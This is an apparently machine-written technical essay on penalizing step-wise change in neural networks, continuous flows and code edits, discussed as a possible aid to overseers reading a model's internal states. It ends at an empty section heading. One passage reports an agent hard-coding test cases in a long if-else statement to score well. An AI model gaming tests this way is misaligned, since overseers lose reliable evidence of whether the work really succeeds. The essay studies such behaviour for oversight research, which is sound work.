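# Penalizing how much each step of a computation changes its input, as an aid to oversight

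## How to measure the change a computation makes, and why an overseer might limit it

A change penalty is a term in a machine learning system's training objective that grows the more each step of the computation changes its input. A step can be one layer of a neural network, one instant of a continuous process, or one revision of a piece of code. Most researchers who built these penalties wanted networks that learn well from little data, run faster, or produce patches that a programmer can review quickly. The penalties might also help an overseer, a person or program that inspects a system's states or outputs to catch errors or unwanted behavior. A computation that moves in small steps could be easier to follow and could leave the system less room for unwanted strategies. Testing either idea requires choosing among several definitions of "small".

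Overseers of language models rely heavily on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe this means of oversight as under threat. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for its model GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its written reasoning remained legible. Journalists have reported that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes data through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. If models do more of their reasoning in internal states that they never put into words, overseers will need a way to read those states.

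### A computation as a sequence of states

A computation with $K$ steps starts with an input $x_0$ and holds $x_k$ after step $k$. We call each of $x_0, x_1, \dots, x_K$ a state.

In a residual network, the states are vectors (long lists of numbers), and each block of layers computes a correction and adds it to its input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) writes this as $y = F(x) + x$. The residual connection carries $x$ forward unchanged, and $F(x)$ is the residual update. If $F(x)$ is zero, the block outputs $x$ unchanged. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have the same structure. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector the residual stream, which is the sum of the original word embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer reads from the stream and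 adds its own update, so the size of a step is the size of that update.

With more layers and smaller updates, the sequence of states starts to look like smooth motion. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) takes this to the limit by replacing the stack of layers with a differential equation, $dh/dt = f(h, t, \theta)$, where $\theta$ is the network's learned weights. The state $h(t)$ is then defined at every instant, and the velocity $f$ corresponds to the residual update.

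Successive drafts of a program also form such a sequence, with text in place of vectors. *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) gives an example in which $x_0$ is a Python function with a one-line bug. Changing that line makes the function pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 instead deleted five lines and inserted 60. Its version passed the same five tests, so a score that counts only passed tests is the same for both repairs.

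Ordinary training has the same blind spot. It adjusts a network's weights to lower a training loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt, receives a reward that rates it, and becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earned a high reward. Usually neither number depends on how the system got from input to output. A change penalty adds that dependence by making the quantity to minimize

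$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{change}.$$

With a penalty weight of $\lambda$, one unit of change counts as much as $\lambda$ units of task loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the penalty has no effect, and when $\lambda$ is very large, leaving the input unchanged minimizes the total loss. A reward can include the same penalty by subtracting it, or can multiply a score for small changes by a score for the task. *CROCODIL* (2026) uses one such minimal-edit reward, which multiplies a score for similarity to the original code by a score for whether the edited code works. Conventions for $\lambda$ vary. In *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020) multiply the task loss by $\lambda$ instead, so a larger $\lambda$ means a weaker penalty.

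### Measuring a path

The displacement of step $k$ is the difference between the state after it and the state before it, $d_k = x_k - x_{k-1}$. Its size $\lVert d_k \rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line length of that difference. Three totals follow from it:

- End-to-end distance, $\lVert x_K - x_0 \rVert$, compares only the input and the final state.
- Path length, $\sum_k \lVert d_k \rVert$, adds up the sizes of all the steps.
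- Squared-step cost, $\sum_k \lVert d_k \rVert^2$, squares each size before adding, so one large step costs more than several small ones of the same total length.

Karkar and colleagues use the squared-step penalty. They call it kinetic energy, a term from physics, or transport cost, a term from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass as efficiently as possible.

Suppose a computation has to get from the point (0,0) to the point (3,4). It can go there in one step, go by way of (3,0), or travel in a straight line with a stop halfway.

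| Path | Step sizes | End-to-end distance | Path length | Squared-step cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single jump | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Detour through (3,0) | 3, 4 | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| Two equal straight steps | 2.5, 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |

End-to-end distance is the same for the jump, the two straight steps and the detour. Path length is greatest for the detour and equal for the other two. The sum of the squared step lengths is lowest for the two straight steps and no higher for the detour than for the jump.

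The squared measure also depends on the number of steps. For a given $K$, its smallest value is $\lVert x_K - x_0 \rVert^2 / K$, reached by taking equal steps along a straight line. Ten equal steps along the line above would give 2.5, and a hundred would give 0.25, although the route is the same. Continuous flows avoid this by fixing the total travel time at one unit and integrating the squared speed. In the discrete version, each step lasts $1/K$, so the sum of squares is multiplied by $K$. The three paths then score 25, 50 and 25, and the advantage of stopping halfway disappears. Without this convention, comparisons between networks of different depths mean little.

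An overseer may care about the size of the largest single step, which none of the totals measures. For example, a reader who can follow steps only up to size 4 can follow the whole detour but not the jump, even though the detour is longer.

Another problem is that these measures depend on the scale of the states. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, without altering the model's behavior. Rotation preserves lengths, so it doesn't affect the measures, but shrinking the states does. Halving every state and scaling the weights to match can leave the network's function unchanged while cutting the squared-step penalty to a quarter. In principle, then, training can lower the penalty without simplifying the computation.

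Drafts of a program need a different measure, usually Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) counts these edits in lines and divides by the length of the buggy program. Zhu and colleagues strip out comments, count the edits in tokens (names, operators, keywords and punctuation marks), and divide by the token count of the longer version. Neither count measures changes in meaning. For example, renaming a variable on thirty lines changes all thirty but usually doesn't affect what the program does.

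### Two claims about oversight

One reason to want small steps is that they make a computation easier to understand. If no step changes the state much, each state stays close to something the overseer already understands. A reviewer who knows a function well can concentrate on the lines a patch changes, and a researcher who can interpret a network's state at layer 10 might reuse that interpretation at layer 11 if the state has hardly changed.

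Limiting the change at each step to aid oversight assumes that the overseer already understands at least one state on the path. It also assumes that distance in the chosen measure tracks difference in meaning. The second assumption seems to me less likely to hold, at least for code, so the phrase "small change" needs care there.

 

Zhu and colleagues made their test problems by damaging working programs, and every damaged program fails its tests. In 50.2% of them, changing a single token repairs the damage, so a reviewer who skims a patch because it is short may miss the one token that determines whether the program works. Small misreadings can also add up, so that someone who follows every step almost correctly is lost by the end.

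The other reason to penalize change is to restrict which strategies a model learns, where a strategy is any way of earning a low loss or a high reward, whether or not the designers had it in mind. Some unwanted strategies may need larger changes than the intended one, and a penalty would then make training less likely to settle on them. Suppose, for illustration, that the intended strategy has a task loss of 0.30 and needs 3 units of change, while the unwanted one has a loss of 0.10 and needs 8. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit, the totals are $0.30 + 3\lambda$ and $0.10 + 8\lambda$, so the intended strategy has the lower total once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.04. If the unwanted strategy instead needed 3 units and the intended one 8, no penalty would help, and raising $\lambda$ would increase the unwanted strategy's advantage.

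So the claim depends on which strategy incurs the smaller penalty, and on whether training finds the strategy that the objective favors. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah (2025) saw training fail to do this with MONA, a method that rewards each action for how good it looks to an evaluator and ignores its later consequences. In one coding task, their agent sometimes wrote a long if-else statement that handled each test case separately, even though a penalty on overlong functions made this suboptimal under the final reward. They penalized length rather than change, but the gap between what an objective favors and what training produces would be the same. Their argument for short steps is close to the restriction claim. They argue that a single action has limited impact, while a plan of many actions can lead to situations unlike any that people have experienced.

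Both claims have a precedent in process supervision, the proposal to judge how a system reaches its answer as well as the answer itself. Ought's 2022 essay *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* argued that systems trained only on results will eventually learn to game the measure of those results. As part of the remedy, it proposed limiting "the amount of uninterpretable intermediate state". Neural networks fit this approach poorly, as Ought acknowledged, because training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network perform well, whether or not people can interpret them.

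The evidence for process supervision comes mostly from written mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared a model trained on final answers with one trained on worked solutions. The two got similar shares of final answers wrong (23.5% and 22.3%). But when the final answer was correct, 19.8% of the first model's solutions contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained one reward model on human ratings of individual steps and another on final answers, then had each pick the best of 100 solutions to recent exam questions. The step-trained model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the other 63.8%. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still rewards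 outcomes alone. The labeling required may help explain why, since the step-trained model took a dataset of 800,000 step labels.

A change penalty is computed by subtracting a step's input from its output, so it needs no labels and works on hidden vectors that no human could grade. But it measures only the size of a step, so it loses the appeal of process supervision, in which a human rater can reject even a small step because it is wrong.

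### Limits on the model and limits on its effects

Limiting how much each step of a computation changes its input is easy to confuse with limiting how far a model itself drifts during fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new task. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, a measure of how much their output probabilities differ, reliably predicts how much the model forgets. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested a penalty on that divergence at three weights on the model Qwen3-8B. The weak penalties left forgetting essentially unchanged, and stronger ones could hold back learning of the new task without restoring the old abilities. These experiments concern drift between models, not steps within a computation, but the same problem could arise in both cases. A measure of change can predict a good result, yet training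 a model to reduce that measure may not produce the result.

Other methods limit what a system does to the world. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses penalizing "change to the environment", and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) writes the objective as $U = u - \mu R$, where $u$ rewards the task, $R$ measures impact and $\mu$ is a weight. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) continues this work with a weight that adjusts during operation. The formula has the same form as a penalty on how much each step changes its input, but $R$ measures impact on the world outside the computer. A network can approve a disastrous payment after only small changes to its hidden states, or write a harmless photo caption after large ones.

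### What would count as evidence

To support the readability claim, experimenters would need pairs of models that differ only in the penalty weight and perform a task equally well, because a model that does less leaves less to read. They would show overseers the intermediate states of both models, ask them to predict the output or find a planted error, and count the successes, since a shorter path is not by itself evidence that anyone understands it better. Hidden states could be read with a lens, a method that translates a state into a ranked list of words.

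To test whether the penalty restricts what models learn, experimenters would need a task with a known unwanted strategy that scores well. They would measure how much change each strategy takes, train many models with and without the penalty, and count how many learn the unwanted one. A model can still learn that strategy if its higher score outweighs the penalty, so the experiments would have to include cases in which the unwanted strategy scores very well. Mathematicians could also prove that some computations require more than a given amount of change. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites a related bound on how much step-by-step computation a transformer can do without writing it down.

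## Kinetic energy penalties and optimal transport in continuous flows

The theory of penalties on squared step size is clearest for neural ordinary differential equations (neural ODEs), which replace separate layers with a learned velocity field $f(z,t)$. Given an input $x$, the network starts a point at $z(0)=x$, moves it along the field until time $T$, and outputs $z(T)$.

No computer can follow that motion exactly, so a numerical solver approximates it in short steps. The simplest solver uses Euler's method, $z_{t+\tau} = z_t + \tau f(z_t,t)$. Chen and colleagues used an adaptive solver, which adjusts its step sizes for each input and takes shorter steps where the motion is hard to approximate. Every step evaluates $f$ at least once, so researchers measure the amount of computation in function evaluations. On large datasets, the number of evaluations became unmanageable. Finlay, Jacobsen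 and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, compare the result to a network with hundreds or even thousands of layers.

### Many routes to the same output

Finlay and colleagues worked on continuous normalizing flows, which are neural ODEs that model a probability distribution. Such a flow carries data (photographs, say) to points that follow a Gaussian, the standard bell-shaped distribution. Run backward, it turns random Gaussian noise into new photographs. Training raises the log-likelihood of the data,

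$$\log p_\theta(x) = \log q(z(x,T)) + \log\left|\det \nabla z(x,T)\right|,$$

where $q$ is the Gaussian density and the determinant measures how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around $x$. Both terms depend only on where $x$ and its close neighbors end up. The route doesn't enter.

For example, suppose a flow on a line has to shift every point by 1 in one unit of time. The motion $z(t) = x + t + a\sin(2\pi t)$ does this for any value of $a$. With $a=0$, each point moves steadily to its destination. With $a=0.5$, it moves to about 0.78 from its starting point, back to about 0.22, and then forward to 1. Both flows give the same likelihood, but the kinetic energy, which is the integral of the squared speed, is $1+2\pi^2a^2$, so it rises from 1 to about 5.9.

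Real flows have thousands of dimensions, and many different flows can match the same data equally well. *OT-Flow* (Onken, Wu Fung and colleagues, 2020) uses this freedom to train a flow that a solver can follow in few steps.

### The cheapest way to move a distribution

Optimal transport tells us which flow a kinetic energy penalty favors. In its static form, the problem is to find a map $S$ that carries one distribution, $p$, onto another, $q$, at the lowest average squared distance:

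$$W_2^2(p,q) = \min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\lVert x - S(x)\rVert^2 .$$

(The general definition also lets a map split the mass at a point.) Suppose $p$ has two equal masses at 0 and 1, and $q$ has them at 1 and 2. Shifting both masses by 1 gives an average squared distance of 1. Leaving the mass at 1 in place and moving the other from 0 to 2 gives an average squared distance of 2. The total distance is the same, but squaring gives more weight to the single long move.

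This version of the problem specifies only starting points and destinations, not the paths between them. In 2000 Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier gave a dynamic version, in which the goal is to find the velocity field $v$ that carries $p$ to $q$ in one unit of time with the least kinetic energy, $\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\lVert v(x_t,t)\rVert^2\,dt$. They proved that the minimum equals $W_2^2(p,q)$.

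*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) proves the equality in two halves. The first half uses the best static map to send each particle to its destination in a straight line at constant speed. A particle that covers distance $D$ in one unit of time has speed $D$ and energy $D^2$, so the average energy equals the static cost. The dynamic minimum therefore can't be higher than the static one.

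For the other half, take any flow from $p$ to $q$, however winding. Each particle satisfies

$$\lVert x_1 - x_0\rVert^2 = \Big\lVert \int_0^1 v\,dt \Big\rVert^2 \le \int_0^1 \lVert v\rVert^2\,dt$$

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Averaging over particles shows that the energy is at least the static cost of the flow's own endpoints, which is at least $W_2^2$. The two sides are equal only if $v$ stays constant along the path, and that is why optimal paths are straight and run at constant speed. A bend or a change of pace uses energy without bringing the particle any closer to its destination.

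The converse fails, because straight paths can lead to needlessly distant endpoints, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) points out. For example, a round Gaussian cloud in the plane can be given a quarter turn by sliding each point along a straight chord to its new position. The cloud looks the same afterward, so the optimal transport moves nothing. But if the cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, the quarter turn moves its points a mean squared distance of 4. A penalty on curvature alone would allow this, while a kinetic energy penalty discourages it because that penalty depends on how far each point ends up from its start as well as on any detours.

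### What K steps have to cost

A network with $K$ layers has a similar lower limit on its squared-step cost. If its displacements $d_1,\dots,d_K$ add up to an end-to-end distance $D$, then

$$D = \Big\lVert \sum_k d_k\Big\rVert \le \sum_k 1\cdot\lVert d_k\rVert \le \sqrt{K}\,\sqrt{\sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert^2}.$$

The first inequality says that a straight line is the shortest route, and the second is Cauchy–Schwarz again. Squaring and rearranging gives

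$$\sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert^2 \ge \frac{D^2}{K}.$$

Equality requires all the steps to have the same direction and the same size.

The limit therefore halves when a designer doubles the depth, unless the penalty divides each squared step by its duration of $1/K$.

Total running time also matters. The least energy needed to cover a distance $D$ in time $T$ is $D^2/T$, so slower travel takes less energy. Finlay and colleagues built their flows from a chain of pieces that each last one unit of time, with 10 pieces for the smallest images and 26 for the largest, and used the same penalty weight throughout. For a given distance, the minimum energy for the longer chain is less than half that for the shorter one, so the same weight did not constrain both equally.

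### Why Finlay and colleagues used two penalties

For $N$ training examples with $m$ dimensions each, they minimize

$$\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^N\left[-\log q(z_i(T)) - \int_0^T \mathrm{div} f\,dt + \lambda_K\int_0^T\lVert f\rVert^2dt + \lambda_J\int_0^T\lVert\nabla f\rVert_F^2\,dt\right].$$

The first term is small when an example lands where the Gaussian has high density. The second accounts for stretching. The divergence of $f$ is the rate at which the flow expands volume around the moving point, and its integral equals the log-determinant in the likelihood. These two terms make up the ordinary training loss.

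The $\lambda_K$ term is the kinetic energy. It makes the whole objective a relaxed form of Benamou and Brenier's problem, which requires the flow to reach $q$ exactly. Here, the likelihood only favors flows that end close to $q$.

The $\lambda_J$ term penalizes the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian $\nabla f$, a matrix that records how the velocity changes as the point shifts slightly in each direction. The norm is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, and it does not measure how far points move. For example, the field $f(z) = 0.01\sin(10{,}000z)$ never exceeds a speed of 0.01, so its kinetic energy is negligible, but its slope reaches 100, so it can push two nearly identical inputs in opposite directions. By contrast, the flow in the earlier example, which shifts every point together with a wobble, has a Jacobian of zero however fast it swings back and forth, because at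 any moment its velocity is the same everywhere on the line.

Finlay and colleagues give two reasons for wanting both terms. One concerns the solver. The force on a moving particle is

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \nabla f\cdot f + \frac{\partial f}{\partial t},$$

so a large Jacobian can produce a large force even when $f$ is small, and the solver then has to shorten its steps. During training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the number of function evaluations rose closely with the Jacobian norm. Their other reason concerns new inputs. The kinetic term straightens paths only for the training examples, and the field may be irregular just beside them.

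They also write that the two terms together keep the force constant or nearly so. That seems too strong, because neither term directly limits $\partial f/\partial t$. A small but very rapid oscillation in time could add little to either penalty and still be hard to integrate.

The Jacobian term adds almost no computation. Training already multiplies the Jacobian by a random vector to estimate the flow's divergence, and the squared length of that product is an unbiased estimate of $\lVert\nabla f\rVert_F^2$. Training starts with $f=0$ everywhere, so the initial flow leaves each input in place and both penalties are zero.

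The baseline was FFJORD, an earlier method that trains the same kind of flow without either penalty. Both penalty weights were 0.01. Bits per dimension measure how well the model predicts held-out images, and lower is better.

| Dataset | Training time without penalties | With penalties | Bits/dim without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 68.5 hours | 24.4 hours | 0.97 | 0.97 |
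| CIFAR-10 | 91.3 hours | 31.8 hours | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| ImageNet, 64×64 pixels | failed | 64.1 hours | – | 3.83 |
| CelebA-HQ faces, 256×256 | not reported | 6.6 days | – | 1.04 |

The penalties made training about 2.8 times faster, with almost no loss of likelihood. On ImageNet, the flow could not train without them because the solver's step size became too small for the computer to represent.

Part of the speedup on MNIST and CIFAR-10 came from a change of solver. FFJORD needed an adaptive solver with a tight error tolerance, because looser tolerances made its training unstable. With the penalties, a simple solver with a fixed step of 0.25 was enough, or 16 function evaluations per piece. The training times therefore reflect both the penalties and the simpler solver they made usable. Finlay and colleagues report that adaptive solvers also needed far fewer evaluations with the penalties.

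An ablation on MNIST, again with the fixed-step solver, tested the two penalties separately. With neither penalty, training broke down just before epoch 50, as the Jacobian norm rose sharply. Each penalty alone controlled the norm, though the Jacobian penalty did so better. The Jacobian penalty also shortened the distance particles traveled. The two penalized quantities therefore tend to rise and fall together in practice, even though neither bounds the other.

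### Other ways to straighten a flow

Onken and colleagues kept the kinetic energy term but restricted the form of the velocity. In OT-Flow, a network learns a scalar potential $\Phi$, and the velocity is its negative gradient, $v = -\nabla\Phi$. Optimal transport always has a velocity of this form. The restriction rules out the velocity field that produced the quarter turn above, because no function can keep decreasing all the way around a circle.

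OT-Flow drops the Jacobian penalty and adds a penalty for violating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which the optimal potential satisfies at every moment. The new penalty helps when the solver takes few steps, because the solver then evaluates the kinetic energy at only a few points and the flow can go wrong between them. In a small test without this penalty, models trained with few time steps performed poorly and had bent paths.

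In the comparison on household power use data, FFJORD took 583 function evaluations per training pass, the method of Finlay and colleagues took 200, and OT-Flow took 40. Training took 68.9, 25.0 and 3.1 hours respectively. OT-Flow's test loss was slightly worse (−0.30, against −0.39 for Finlay's method and −0.37 for FFJORD). On a particle physics dataset, Finlay's method used the fewest evaluations, 16 against OT-Flow's 24. Onken and colleagues attribute most of their training speedup to a faster exact formula for the divergence, so the shorter training time is weak evidence of how much straighter the paths became.

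Rectified flow straightens paths without penalizing anything. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022), in *Flow Straight and Fast*, draw a random noise vector $X_0$ and a training image $X_1$, pick a point $X_t = (1-t)X_0 + tX_1$ on the line between them, and train a network to predict the direction $X_1 - X_0$ from $X_t$ and $t$. Lines from many different pairs pass through the same region, so the best prediction is their average direction,

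$$v(x,t) = \mathbb{E}[X_1 - X_0 \mid X_t = x].$$

Following these averages gives a curved flow that still ends at the right distribution. A second round of training, called reflow, straightens it by using the trained flow to produce new pairs of noise and image and training a new network on them.

Liu and colleagues prove that no round raises the average transport cost, for any convex cost. They measure straightness by

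$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\lVert (Z_1 - Z_0) - \dot Z_t\rVert^2\,dt,$$

where $Z_t$ is the flow's state and $\dot Z_t$ its velocity. The measure is zero when every particle moves in a straight line at constant speed. The lowest value over the first $K$ rounds is at most the original squared distance divided by $K$. They advise against many rounds, because each one adds estimation error.

A perfectly straight flow needs only one Euler step, $Z_1 = Z_0 + v(Z_0,0)$. Liu and colleagues reported a Fréchet Inception distance (FID) of 4.85 for one-step generation on CIFAR-10. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

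Hertrich, Chambolle and Delon (2025) note in *On the Relation between Rectified Flows and Optimal Transport* that adding a velocity penalty to the training loss changes the flow's final distribution. Suppose a point should travel a distance of 1, and the task loss is its squared distance from that target. If traveling a distance $s$ adds a penalty of $\lambda s^2$, the total loss is $(1-s)^2 + \lambda s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1/(1+\lambda)$. The point therefore stops short of the target for any positive $\lambda$. An exactly trained rectified flow does not have this bias.

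Hertrich and colleagues show that even with velocities restricted to gradients of a potential, a rectified flow can converge to a transport that isn't optimal. In one counterexample, the distribution has separate regions, and the flow is optimal within each region but not overall. Image datasets often have such gaps between regions.

Two rounds don't always produce straight paths either. In *Setting Things Straight*, Pham, Roy and colleagues (2026) work out exactly when two rounds are enough for two families of distributions. For mixtures of round Gaussian clusters, the answer depends on how far apart the cluster centers are. When the conditions fail, they construct flows that stay bent after the second round, which they believe nobody had done before. They also give a way to estimate the remaining bend from data, so that engineers can decide when to stop.

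### Whether low energy helps or harms the samples

Most of the recent evidence on image quality comes from flows trained on better pairs of noise and image. Random pairing needlessly sends noise to distant images. A method that requires less computation solves a small optimal transport problem within each batch of $k$ noise vectors and $k$ images, and trains on the resulting pairs.

In *Expected Batch Optimal Transport Plans and Consequences for Flow Matching*, Boïté, Delon and Nadjahi (2026) trained separate models with $k$ from 1 to 8,192 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The transport cost fell steadily as $k$ grew. Image quality improved mainly when the solver had only 10 function evaluations. With more evaluations the benefit shrank, and on SVHN large batches made the images worse at 50 and 100 evaluations.

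*Optimal Transport Flow Matching by Design* (2026) reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10. Its flows had at most half the curvature of those from the next straightest method, but all the methods converged to similar quality as the number of steps increased. Straight paths mostly help when a solver takes few steps, because with enough steps it can follow a curved path almost as well.

Low energy can also go with worse images. In *A Kinetic Energy Perspective of Flow Matching*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy of each path in a pretrained image generator and divided the images into thirds by energy. High-energy images matched their intended class better. At one setting, the median score from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image fits a text, was 23.52 for the lowest third and 25.12 for the highest. High-energy paths also tended to end in regions with few training examples.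 On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between energy and local density reached −0.65. If that pattern holds during training, an energy penalty would penalize unusual outputs most.

Very high energy accompanied memorization. Li and colleagues trained a flow on only 1,024 face images for two million iterations. Quality stopped improving after about 10,000 iterations, but energy kept rising, and by the end 98% of the generated images were near-copies of training images. The inequality behind $D^2/K$ helps explain the link. A particle that must close a gap $g$ in the remaining time $1-t$ needs energy of at least $g^2/(1-t)$, so a late correction onto one exact training image takes a lot of energy.

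They then rescaled a trained model's velocity without retraining it. Slowing the last 40% of the motion cut memorization from 37.3% to 19.4% but raised FID from 16.7 to 86.6. Speeding up the early motion improved FID to 11.3 and left memorization about the same. Combining mild versions of both changes gave an FID of 14.4 and memorization of 31.2%.

These results are weak evidence about training penalties, because a flow trained under a penalty can learn a shorter route to a good image, whereas slowing a finished flow stops it before it reaches one. The results do suggest that the timing of motion matters as well as the amount, and a single total doesn't measure timing.

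### What an observer could use

Finlay and colleagues wanted integration to take less compute and be more stable, and they achieved both. No one in these experiments tried to read the intermediate states, but some of the measurements are relevant to what an observer could learn from those states.

Flows differ in how early the destination can be predicted from the current state. Boïté and colleagues tested this with 100 target points in 20 dimensions, computing the probability of the most likely target given the state at time $t$. That probability rose sooner with larger transport batches. On a perfectly straight flow, an observer who knows the state and velocity at any time can calculate the endpoint exactly, as $z_t + (1-t)v$. On the wobbling flow with $a=0.5$, the same calculation at the start predicts a shift of about 4.1, when the actual shift is 1. Liu and colleagues measure straightness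 as the average squared error when the endpoint is predicted from the starting point and the velocity at a random time.

The Jacobian norm limits how much a tiny error in reading a state can affect the predicted endpoint. Over the remaining time, the error can grow by a factor of at most $\exp\left(\int\lVert\nabla f\rVert_F\,dt\right)$. If the norm is 2 for one unit of time, this factor is about 7.4. Kinetic energy gives no such bound, so the Jacobian penalty is more useful to an overseer who relies on approximate readings.

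Knowing the destination early could help an overseer stop a bad output before it is complete, but it wouldn't explain how the system arrived at that output. On a perfectly straight path, each intermediate state is a weighted average of the input and the output, so anyone who has those two learns nothing more from the states in between. The computation that determines the destination happens inside $f$, when the network computes its first velocity. In the flows of Finlay and colleagues, each piece of $f$ is a four-layer convolutional network, and neither of their penalties directly limits how far those layers move the hidden states.

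## Penalizing layer updates in residual networks and continuous-depth transformers

In a residual network, a change penalty can act on the layers themselves. Each block computes $x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k)$, which is one step of Euler's method with a step length of 1, so the kinetic energy integral becomes a sum of squared residual updates:

$$C = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lVert v_k(x_k)\rVert^2.$$

The network computes every $v_k(x_k)$ anyway, so the penalty adds almost nothing to the cost of training.

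### Choosing the network that moves its data least

Karkar and colleagues divide an image classifier into three parts. An encoder turns the image into an array of the size the residual blocks use, a stack of these blocks moves the array (the "transport"), and a final classifier assigns a class based on where it ends up. The penalty applies only to the residual blocks. In most of the experiments the encoder was pretrained and frozen, so the network could not lower the penalty by shrinking the blocks' inputs. The classifier could still learn larger weights, which would let smaller displacements separate the classes.

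Many networks fit the same training images perfectly but treat new images differently. Among them, Karkar and colleagues look for the one that moves its data least:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{x}\sum_{k}\lVert v_k(x_k)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}(\theta)=0,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the training loss. Here, unlike in a generative flow, nobody fixes the final distribution in advance. Any arrangement that lets the classifier separate the classes will do. In the continuous version of the problem, they prove that a minimum exists and that it moves the data by optimal transport to whichever arrangement it reaches. There may be several such minima.

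The training algorithm enforces the constraint gradually. It alternates between a few batches of gradient descent on $C(\theta) + \lambda_i\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ and the update

$$\lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i + \tau\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_{i+1}).$$

Since $\lambda$ multiplies the task loss, the change penalty has a relative weight of $1/\lambda$. On MNIST, $\lambda$ started at 5 and $\tau$ was 1, so the penalty's initial weight was 0.2. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a loss of about 2.3. If the loss were still 2.3 at the first update, $\lambda$ would rise to 7.3 and the penalty's weight would fall to 0.14. The penalty therefore weakens faster on harder tasks. Its weight never increases, so the pressure toward small steps is strongest early in training.

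### Correlation and intervention

Before adding a penalty, Karkar and colleagues trained many nine-block networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 from different random initializations. On both datasets, lower transport cost on the test images correlated strongly with higher test accuracy. The correlation alone doesn't show that moving data less makes a network more accurate, because the networks differed in the type and scale of their initial weights, and large initial weights could both lengthen the steps and harm learning in some other way.

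A toy experiment tested the penalty on a network trained to separate two concentric circles of points in a plane. With well-chosen initial weights, a nine-block network reached 100% test accuracy. With initial weights drawn from a much wider distribution, accuracy averaged 98% over 100 runs, and the points moved chaotically from block to block. Adding the penalty while keeping this poor initialization raised accuracy to 99.7% and made the motion more orderly.

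The 99.7% comes from a fixed penalty weight, and the adaptive algorithm reached 99.4%. Both runs also used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside each block. Without it, the penalty sometimes did serious harm:

| Two-circles setup | No penalty | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad initialization, with batch normalization | 98.0% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Bad initialization, without | 90.2% | 89.7% | 79.1% |
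| 100 blocks, with batch normalization | 99.4% | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 100 blocks, without | 89.1% | 69.7% | 75.7% |
| Only 50 data points, with batch normalization | 92.9% | 94.4% | 96.0% |
| Only 50 data points, without | 88.2% | 93.5% | 95.8% |

So the penalty can cause better accuracy, but the strong correlation across networks is a poor guide to when it will.

On real images, the penalty helped most when training data were scarce, with one exception at the very bottom of the range. These results use the adaptive algorithm:

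| Dataset | Training images | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 56.4% | 70.0% |
| MNIST | 200 | 74.9% | 82.0% |
| MNIST | 500 | 90.8% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 27.0% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 91.5% | 91.9% |
| CIFAR-100, larger network (ResNeXt-50) | 50,000 | 73.0% | 76.1% |

Each figure is the highest test accuracy reached at any point in training, averaged over repeated runs, so the figures in both columns are biased upward. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, a fixed penalty weight did slightly worse than no penalty (91.4%), so accuracy also depends on how the weight is scheduled during training.

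The MNIST gains fit the idea that a penalty changes which solution training finds. Many rules can tell the digits apart in a hundred training images, and the penalized networks learned rules that worked better on new images. Accuracy doesn't show what those rules were, or whether the penalty would make a network less likely to learn a rule that scores well for the wrong reasons.

Karkar and colleagues also looked at the intermediate states on MNIST. They used the encoder of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, and turned each block's output back into a picture with the matching decoder. The pictures changed much less from block to block in the network with the penalty, though the two networks were almost equally accurate (99.3% with the penalty and 99.4% without).

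They presented these pictures as examples and did not measure what anyone could learn from them. Stable pictures may even hide what an overseer wants to know. The network must have separated the ten digits by the last block, so the information that determines its classification must be in changes that barely alter the picture. Someone looking at the pictures could recognize the input at every block and still not know how the network would classify it.

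### Low transport cost without a penalty

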